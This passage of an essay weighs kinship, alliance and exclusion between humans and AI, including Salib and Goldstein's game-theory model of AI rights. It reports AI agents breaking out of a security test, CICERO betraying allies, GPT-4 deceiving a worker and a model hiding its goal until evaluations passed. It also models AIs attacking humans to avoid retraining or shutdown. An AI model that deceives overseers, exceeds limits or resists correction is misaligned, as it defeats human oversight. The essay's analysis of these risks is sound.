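The reasoning is that two sets of goals can favour the same ordinary choices but lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues either of them to an extreme. Exam results, for example, partly reflect how much pupils have learned. But a headteacher who cared only about results and had unlimited power could choose the pupils, write the questions and mark the answers herself. The results would then be superb but would no longer reflect how much the pupils had learned. A superintelligence could choose among far more options than any headteacher, so a small mistake in its goals might matter a great deal.

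This doesn't show that AIs will make the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's reply that one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet systems that learn to generate pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Machines that learn from human writing may likewise pick up our dislike of boredom.

If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, however, machines aren't the only ones who would ruin the future. Carlsmith says that some of his own friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside a simulation. To see the difficulty, imagine two people and an AI:

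- Ana thinks that only happiness matters. With unlimited power, she would fill the galaxy with minds that relive one blissful moment for ever.
- Ben wants a galaxy full of friendships, discoveries and variety.
- The AI learned its values from human writing and wants much the same as Ben, except that it doesn't mind if the discoveries are staged.

All three would run a food bank in much the same way. The invented scores below show how Ana and Ben would each rate the galaxy if each of the three arranged it. A score of 0 means the result is no better than an empty galaxy, and 100 means it matches the scorer's own ideal.

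| Who arranges the galaxy | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 100 |
| The AI | 15 | 40 |

If Ben will trust only those who would give him a galaxy worth at least 50, he must exclude both the AI and Ana. If he lowers the pass mark to 30, the AI passes but Ana still doesn't. No pass mark admits Ana and excludes the AI, and Ana has the same problem with Ben. If the AI wanted only paperclips, both of them would score its galaxy 0, and a low enough pass mark would admit both humans and exclude the AI, but they would pass because of their values, not just for being human.

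Ben might reply that he and Ana agree more than they realise. They have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so if she thought for long enough, she might come to care about friendship and discovery for their own sake. He might then rate her galaxy 90. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but says he hasn't heard an argument for it and doesn't know how anyone would become confident of it.

Yudkowsky's own views make it harder to defend treating machines as outsiders. He says that reality corrects our false beliefs but doesn't correct our values in the same way, so an AI that reflected on its goals could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of humans. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others want only to reduce suffering. They think in similar ways, but with enough power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the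 second might prefer it empty. Pure egoists are a simpler case. Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, and they could reflect indefinitely without agreeing.

Humans are surely more like each other than like most minds that someone could build, but nobody knows whether they are alike *enough* to meet the standard that someone with absolute power must get everything right. Carlsmith himself expects that a great many people with such power would create a much better world than one full of paperclips. And if a shared upbringing is part of what makes people alike, an AI that has learned from human culture will share some of that upbringing.

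In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception, and that we likewise can't predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that this argument would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. Some people told him that AIs might change faster, but he doubts that this matters, because human culture changes quickly too.

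His readers disagreed about how much anyone could have predicted. One said that a taste for ice cream was predictable, since creatures that evolved to look for sugar will like anything sweet. Another agreed about simple cases like ice cream but said nobody could have predicted poetry or monasteries. Both may be right. If so, we could predict some of what a new kind of mind will want but would have to find out the rest.

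### Power that nobody can check

Ben has never needed to know what Ana would do with a galaxy, because she will never have that much power. Carlsmith argues that people with different values live together partly because of laws, incentives and limits on each other's power, so the problem of AI is partly about the balance of power. One commenter on his essay points out that every new baby may grow up to disagree with us and adds to the number of people who share power with us, yet few of us would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The commenter concludes that an argument against AI must be flawed if it implies that we should be alarmed by babies.

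That's a good objection to the claim that anyone with different values is a threat. It is less reassuring about machines, which might become so powerful that people could not limit them. Having many AIs with different goals would not be enough to protect people either. Carlsmith imagines AIs that want staples and AIs that want drawing pins, all fighting and trading with each other. No single AI would be a dictator, but there might still be no people left.

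Carlsmith suggests a different approach in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote in 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it pursued them as hard as it could. But developers could aim for machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever they might gain by it. The machines wouldn't need human-like motives to refuse reliably, just as systems that recognise cats in photographs are reliable enough to use even though they sometimes make mistakes that no human would make.

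Carlsmith gives some evidence that today's AIs aren't as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They learn concepts such as honesty early in training, and they have mostly misbehaved for recognisable reasons, such as to finish a task. But he also finds some records of their reasoning creepy, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain machines cleverer than we are. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a security test, so there is less reason than in 2025 to expect AIs' motives to restrain them. Still, if he is right, people need to know what a machine will refuse to do more than whether it shares their idea of a good future.

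### The alien fleet

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* with this story and says he could take either side, depending on what the machines were like. But he finds that something in him would resist even if they were conscious individuals who loved art and philosophy.

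To explain this, Alexander imagines that scientists detect a massive alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours. Perhaps we could still defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus, and Alexander bets that even Page would want to. He doesn't think wanting to stop them makes anyone a bigot, and says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people.

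Alexander thinks that the defenders are relying on the rights to life, liberty and property, which are more basic than the loyalty to kin that seems to move them. We can test this by changing who is attacking whom. If the fleet carried human beings from a long-lost colony, the invaders would be our kin, but we would have just as much reason to fight them. If a human fleet set out to exterminate peaceful aliens, loyalty to the species would favour the humans. Some people would no doubt cheer for them, but it is hard to believe that the aliens would be wrong to defend themselves. A right to resist attack explains both judgements, neither of which follows from loyalty to kin.

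People can have a good reason to resist a machine that tries to kill them without defining humanity or feeling any bond with whoever comes after it. They may also be loyal to humanity, but the original story can't show this, since either loyalty or self-preservation would lead them to fight.

The motives would be easier to tell apart if the newcomers arrived peacefully. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, but who spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. By ordinary liberal standards, this is their own business, like collecting stamps. Carlsmith stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this. He also thinks that someone who woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclippers should mostly leave it alone, even if able to improve it. This tolerance doesn't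 extend to torturing a child at home, or a digital mind on a home computer.

In a variation on Alexander's example, the aliens behave as well as the sect does. They ask for permission to land, buy some desert and obey the law. They are better than we are at nearly every job, and they have large families. Three hundred years later, although nobody has attacked anyone, the aliens own almost everything and the last few thousand humans live on an island.

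People could object to this for reasons that have nothing to do with loyalty. If the aliens had outbid people for farmland, many humans might have gone hungry without anybody breaking a law, and they could fairly complain about the property rules. We might also doubt that the peace would last. The Wampanoag made a treaty with the English colonists at Plymouth in 1621, but the two were at war by 1675.

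These objections would not apply if the humans were rich and safe throughout and just had fewer children in each generation. Alexander allows for this in one of his own stories, where humans may die out because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force. Anyone who still objects to replacement in this case must care about something besides the right to resist attack. She may be loyal to humanity, as the people who resist Williams's alien rulers are, or she may want human beings to finish what they began. She then needs some account of who counts as human, and this is where people are most likely to disagree with her.

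### What can justify keeping machines out

Carlsmith notes that self-defence can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, including killing, if they are necessary and proportionate. This applies to both human and machine attackers, and it doesn't justify force against machines that have done nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson argues that AIs needn't form a single side, just as clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united but don't think of themselves as a team. Another commenter replies that unless many AIs are reliably on our side, the outcome for us may be the same.

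Copies of a single AI are a harder case. We wouldn't imprison a murderer's identical twin, but if one copy attacks people in certain circumstances, the others will probably do the same in those circumstances, and it seems reasonable to switch them off before they do.

People facing a much stronger opponent have to predict an attack rather than wait for it, and a machine's values are part of the evidence. Its values can also justify refusing to give it power that nobody could take back, since it might do terrible things with that power even if it had behaved perfectly until then. The same is true of Ana and any other human. But strange values don't justify using force against someone who keeps to her own property and harms nobody there.

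Group membership justifies less than either of these once the machines exist. It may be a reason to rescue a human first or to spend money on human schools, but it can't justify killing or enslaving a peaceful outsider. It can justify more before the machines exist. Hanson objects in Quillette to comparing future AIs with invading aliens, partly because the AIs aren't here yet. That is fair, but it also makes machines easier to exclude, because nobody is turned away when a mind is never built. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who follows moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally. People who merely prefer a human future can therefore decline to build machine successors without wronging them.

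After that, membership might still be a reason to keep political power in human hands for a while. Countries don't let visitors vote in national elections, and few people call this prejudice. But a country that permanently denied the vote to families who had lived there peacefully for generations would need a better reason than that they were foreign. Conscious machines that had worked among us for a century could make the same complaint, and people who still wanted to deny them the vote would have to point to what they might do with it.

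## Treating machines as allies, and what becomes harder when they are treated as outsiders

People who treat machines as outsiders can still make deals with them, just as merchants have long traded with foreigners whose customs they disliked. Williams suspected that a non-aggression pact might be the most that two very different species could manage. But such a pact is unreliable protection if either side can gain by breaking it.

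In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people should, for their own safety, let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They try to show how these rights could give humans and AIs good reason to keep the peace. The argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, says there is almost no other formal modelling of conflict between humans and such AIs, so much depends on Salib and Goldstein's model.

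### Why each side attacks

The model covers AIs that can plan strategically and whose goals conflict at least partly with ours. They are moderately powerful, so they might win a fight with humanity but couldn't be sure of it. For simplicity, the model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another.

Under present law, whoever builds an AI owns it and may switch it off or retrain it at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Once replaced, the AI can't pursue its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable everyone who would take the company's side, which might be all humans. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

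| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs that form a *prisoner's dilemma*. If people leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and people are in the same position. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 in peace.

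A promise not to attack would not help, because either side would still gain by breaking it. A contract would not help either, because if the AIs broke it by wiping out humanity, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. The threat of punishment has little effect on an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

People who felt some affection for machines might prefer a law that protects the machines from the worst treatment, such as deletion, but still makes them work. Suppose that under this law AIs get a payoff of 1,500 when they obey, and humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so the result is peace. But if people grew fonder of the AIs and stopped exploiting them, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking, so greater kindness would make people less safe.

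This peace is also fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to go on exploiting them, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no law of this kind could satisfy both. The AIs might not trust the law anyway, because every protection requires people to give something up, and they would be tempted to withdraw it.

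These results assume that the AIs would be willing to attack people who left them in peace. A machine that returned our affection would have different payoffs. But if its makers could reliably give it such feelings, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

### What enforceable contracts change

Ordinary trade involves a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6, their owner values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. The buyer could gain more by taking the goods without paying, and the seller could gain more by keeping both the goods and the money. If no one can enforce the deal, neither will risk it. In the model, honest trade is worth 3 to each side and successful cheating is worth 5. If a court makes cheats pay compensation and costs, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides prefer to be honest.

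Humans and AIs could make many such deals, each small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. At present nobody could make the customer keep that agreement, and the AI's owner could take the computing time away. The AI would therefore need both enforceable contracts and a right to own property. It would also need a right to sue anyone who damaged it, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you is a threat. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets. Many of the victims were rich merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with the merchants who remained.

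If each deal is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 deals are worth more than the attack. The two sides can keep trading indefinitely, so peace can eventually be worth far more than conquest.

This calculation leaves out *discounting*, giving less weight to later gains, either from impatience or because trade might stop. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal counts for a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). That exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994, so if either side discounts each deal by more than 0.06%, no number of deals will be enough. At one deal a day, that limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year, and at a thousand deals a day it hardly matters. The argument therefore works only if trade creates value quickly compared with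 what an attacker could seize.

The model also assumes that an attacker gives up whatever it has already earned from trade. A shorter version of the game in the article's appendix lasts three rounds, with each deal worth 4 and a successful attack worth 10 in total. After two deals, each side has 8. A third deal would bring this to 12, which is better than the 10 from attacking, but an attacker who could keep the first 8 would finish with 18. Some earnings would surely survive a war. For example, an AI that had bought computing time to search for prime numbers would still have the primes it had found. Future trade therefore has to be worth more than an attack, and a long record of honest dealing may not protect anyone.

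Even when future trade is worth more than an attack, each side still has to believe the other will trade. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both turn up. Suppose peaceful trade is worth *V* in the long run, and an AI thinks humans will attack with probability *p* before it has earned anything. It then expects (1 − *p*)*V* from trading and 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*) from attacking. Trading is better only if *p* is below (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000).

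| Value of long-run trade to each side | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still better |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

When trade is barely better than conquest, even slight suspicion is enough to start a war. Peace can survive much more suspicion when the gains from trade are larger. The danger of suspicion is one reason Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while the AIs are still weak. People would then be paying for work they could have taken by force, which should help convince the AIs that people intend to cooperate.

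Some evidence from human history suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the parties were all human, with similar bodies and needs.

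### What happens when a condition fails

The bargain works only if the two sides keep dealing with each other, both obey the same courts, each has something to sell, and neither is strong enough to win a conflict easily.

If both sides know when trade will end, each has a reason to attack on the last day. Once both expect that, neither gains by waiting, so each has a reason to attack the day before, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no fixed end.

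Courts have to protect humans and AIs from each other. AIs gain nothing from signing contracts if judges won't rule against humans who cheat them, and humans gain nothing if courts can't make rich and capable AIs obey. Contract rights would at least give AIs something to lose. A court could fine an AI that broke the law or ban it from certain kinds of business, much as a lawyer can lose his licence for misconduct.

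The need for something to sell is harder to meet, because AIs may eventually do every job better than people can. Even then, people could have a *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less than others would to do a particular job. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She pays Betty $300 to do it instead, although Betty takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, to save its computing power for primes.

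This works if the AI is short of advanced chips, which people can live without, but not if it is short of energy, which people need to stay alive. In that case, the AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". An AI might also want to buy land or mines from people, but that trade would stop once it owned them all.

Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of everything, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would be worth 40% to each, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 76% to them and only 4% to us, so a peaceful division might leave humans with barely more than 4%. If the AIs were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, they would have no reason to bargain, because we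 would have nothing to offer them. Salib and Goldstein agree that giving AIs rights would make no difference in that case.

An ally could therefore keep every agreement and still take humanity's leading place on Earth, like the law-abiding aliens who ended up owning almost everything.

The law could try to stop AIs from becoming that strong. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They also suggest building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt the AIs much more than it hurt us.

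Machines have their own reasons to fear an attack. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that massacring a human population destroys a country's economic production, whereas someone who hacked or replaced a population of digital minds could leave the hardware intact and take over its output. This would tempt people as well as AIs, so a machine with property rights might still doubt that humans would leave it alone.

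### Taking advantage of machines that cooperate

People's behavior in experiments suggests that such doubts would be reasonable. *Algorithm Exploitation*, a 2021 paper by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which participants played economic games with either another person or an AI. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human partner, but they cooperated with it less. Many took advantage of the AI's cooperation, so fear of being cheated does not explain the difference.

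*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a follow-up, describes two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player decides whether to rely on the second, who can then return the favour or keep more of the money. Each participant played only once, without talking to the other player, and their points were converted into real earnings. The paper compares the choices of 604 Americans, who cooperated less with AIs than with people, with those of 600 participants in Japan, who treated the two alike.

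Salib and Goldstein would expect people to cheat under roughly these conditions, in which nobody could enforce an agreement and nobody would meet the same partner again. The results therefore support the case for enforcement more than they count against an alliance. It also isn't clear that the participants did anything wrong, because a program that can't spend money loses nothing when someone takes its points. An AI that used its earnings to buy computing time would have a stronger claim to have been wronged.

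A test of the bargain would need the two sides to keep dealing with each other. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* describes a design that comes closer. The player and the algorithm take turns trusting each other over a series of rounds, and the algorithm cooperates 75% of the time in one session and 25% in another. Researchers could add a penalty for cheating and see whether people then treated an algorithm as honestly as they treat a person. They would also need to find out whether people would vote for such a penalty, because someone who feels no guilt about cheating a machine may see no point in a law against it.

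### When one machine misbehaves

An AI could keep all its agreements and still lose people's trust because of something another AI had done. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 720 participants judged either a chatbot or a human assistant, which in some cases had acted immorally. The immoral behaviour made people think worse of the assistant and of its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. They thought the group was more likely to act immorally, less likely to act well and less deserving of moral concern.

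In the first experiment, people blamed other chatbots and other humans alike for what one had done. The second experiment gave the individual a name or described it simply as an AI or a human. People still blamed other AIs, but they no longer blamed other humans. Manoli and her co-authors suggest that people see AIs as more alike because they see them as an outgroup.

In the stag hunt, this kind of blame could be dangerous. If one company's AI commits fraud and people turn against every AI, honest AIs have more reason to expect an attack. Good conduct would no longer protect them, so they would also have less reason to behave well.

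But blame can reasonably extend to copies of the system that misbehaved. An AI from a different company, with different training, is more like a stranger who shares the culprit's profession. Courts could therefore suspend every copy of a system that had broken the law and leave unrelated systems alone. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related AIs might share responsibilities as well as rights.

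### Laws that rule out legal personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. In 2022, Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Its list also includes bodies of water, plants and the weather, so the legislators may have been thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers as about AI.

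A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and preventing them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

Without some form of legal personhood, an AI can't own what it earns or sue someone who cheats it. These statutes therefore directly block the bargain in the states that have them. Elsewhere the effect is much the same for now, because AIs are property by default and a judge is unlikely to enforce a contract with one.

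Legal personhood need not imply that its holder is conscious or human. Corporations can own property and make contracts, though nobody thinks they have feelings. A legislature could give AIs a similarly limited status. But lawmakers who think of personhood as an honour are likely to refuse it, even if granting it would serve their own interests.

### Learning from stories about hostile AI

The way people write about AI may also affect how it behaves. Language models learn from text, some of it written by people who expect AI to deceive or destroy us. A model that learns it is an AI might then imitate the AIs described in that text.

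Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text described AIs behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

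This is good evidence that such text can influence a model, because the researchers controlled what the models read. It is weaker evidence about the most capable systems, which go through much more training afterwards. Choosing a good action in a short imaginary scenario is also easier than behaving well for weeks with access to money and computers.

Writing that describes machines as enemies could therefore help make them enemies if developers train new models on it. It doesn't follow that people should stop warning about AI, because a society that couldn't discuss the danger would struggle to prevent it. Developers can leave such warnings out of the training data or add examples of AIs that behave well.

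### Attempts to avoid two opposing sides

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It says that humans created Claude and the record of human civilisation shaped it, so Claude need not feel like an outsider or think of humans and AIs as two opposing camps. It also acknowledges that Claude is a new and strange kind of entity.

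This combines elements of kinship and alliance. Claude's origin in human culture is supposed to give it a place among us, as Hanson thought such an origin would. But Anthropic also sets terms, and for now it wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values. Claude may object when it disagrees, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or escape to get its way. In return, the company says it will explain its reasoning, ask for Claude's views and allow it more autonomy as trust grows. It admits it can't promise Claude a future in which people treat AIs well.

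Claude can't enforce any of these terms. Anthropic owns it and can rewrite the constitution, so Salib and Goldstein would say that a model with conflicting goals had little reason to rely on them. Anthropic is trying to build a model whose goals don't conflict with ours, so that it would accept oversight without needing a bargain. If this works, there will be much less to negotiate. But a model trained on the constitution will probably talk about friendship with humanity whether or not it would act as a friend, so people need to judge it by what it does.

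Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested a different relationship. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that people won't be able to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves, and said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

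Most talk of kinship makes humans the parents and machines the children. Hinton reverses this and makes us the dependants. His proposal doesn't require people to feel anything in particular about the machines, because babies don't need a theory about their mothers. It depends instead on how the machine feels about us, or at least on whether it acts as if it cared.

Giving machines maternal instincts, if it could work, would help where bargaining fails. A baby has nothing to sell and couldn't win a fight, but its mother looks after it anyway. Hinton thinks a machine with such instincts would not want to remove them, because it would not want us to die, but he concedes he doesn't know how to create them. Mothers also make decisions for their children, which we accept partly because the children will grow up, whereas humanity might remain dependent forever. And a mother who loves her own baby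 may be ruthless towards other people's, so it would matter a great deal whom the machine regarded as its children.

### The case for keeping a distance

People who prefer to treat machines as outsiders can point to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which suggests that nobody can rely on current AI agents to stay within the limits people set.

Nobody had offered the agents anything in return for respecting those limits, so the incident doesn't show how AIs would behave if they had a contract and something to lose by breaking it. But an agent that won't stay inside a test may not honour a contract either, particularly if it thinks nobody will notice. The agents also cooperated with each other, which counts against relying on AIs to keep one another in check.

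AIs can also be false allies. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it then breaks. In a safety test, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person to get a worker's help with a puzzle designed to keep out robots. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, and it reasoned that it should seem aligned until it had passed its evaluations.

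These examples help establish that AIs can reason strategically, as the bargaining model requires. They also show why friendly behaviour can be poor evidence of friendly intentions. An AI that planned to attack once it was strong enough would have good reason to keep its contracts until then, and contract rights would let it earn money to become stronger.

Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain if AIs have no rights, so the worst that rights can do is postpone it and make it more destructive. But this near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. They concede that someone could model the situation as a different game, and that it might be wise, if feasible, to forbid dangerous AIs until developers can make them safe. If people can prevent or control such machines, there may be no war to avert, and giving the machines wealth could create a rival.

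Companies that sell artificial companions may encourage people to see machines as friends because they profit from their customers' attachment. Such a company could design a companion to plead for its freedom because some customers would find that more lifelike, and those customers might then campaign for rights that mainly benefited the company. People who keep some distance are more likely to ask who owns the machine and who profits from it.

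Contracts would not necessarily solve this. Bostrom and Shulman think that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for a highly capable AI, because someone can engineer the AI to consent. An unusually compliant AI could also copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. If a company made a million AIs that were happy to hand over their earnings, people might think they were trading with allies when they were trading with the company.

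Rights given to AIs might also be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein think it is better to grant them too early than too late, since people would unite to withdraw them if AIs did something terrible. That may be true after an open attack. But if people lost control gradually, there might be no single event to unite them, and by the time they became worried, AIs might own companies that everyone depended on.

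Present AIs are not very good at looking after their own interests. One customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Most American states let children cancel contracts because children make foolish bargains. Salib and Goldstein similarly accept that AIs should not have contract rights until they can use those rights to their own benefit.

Letting AIs vote would be riskier than letting them make contracts, since copies of an AI could outvote everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to regulate the mass production of minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. The contract proposal doesn't include voting rights. But AIs that owned property would have an interest in how governments taxed it, and they could hire people to campaign on their behalf.

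People can be cautious about machines without treating them simply as enemies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people may owe misaligned AIs compensation for the restrictions that public safety requires. People could store copies of these AIs and compensate them once it was safe. This would give an AI something to hope for without giving it money or power now. The AI might doubt that people would ever keep the promise, but the promise is easier to believe because storing a copy costs little. Bostrom and Shulman also recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of existing people, which would leave the two sides less to fight over.
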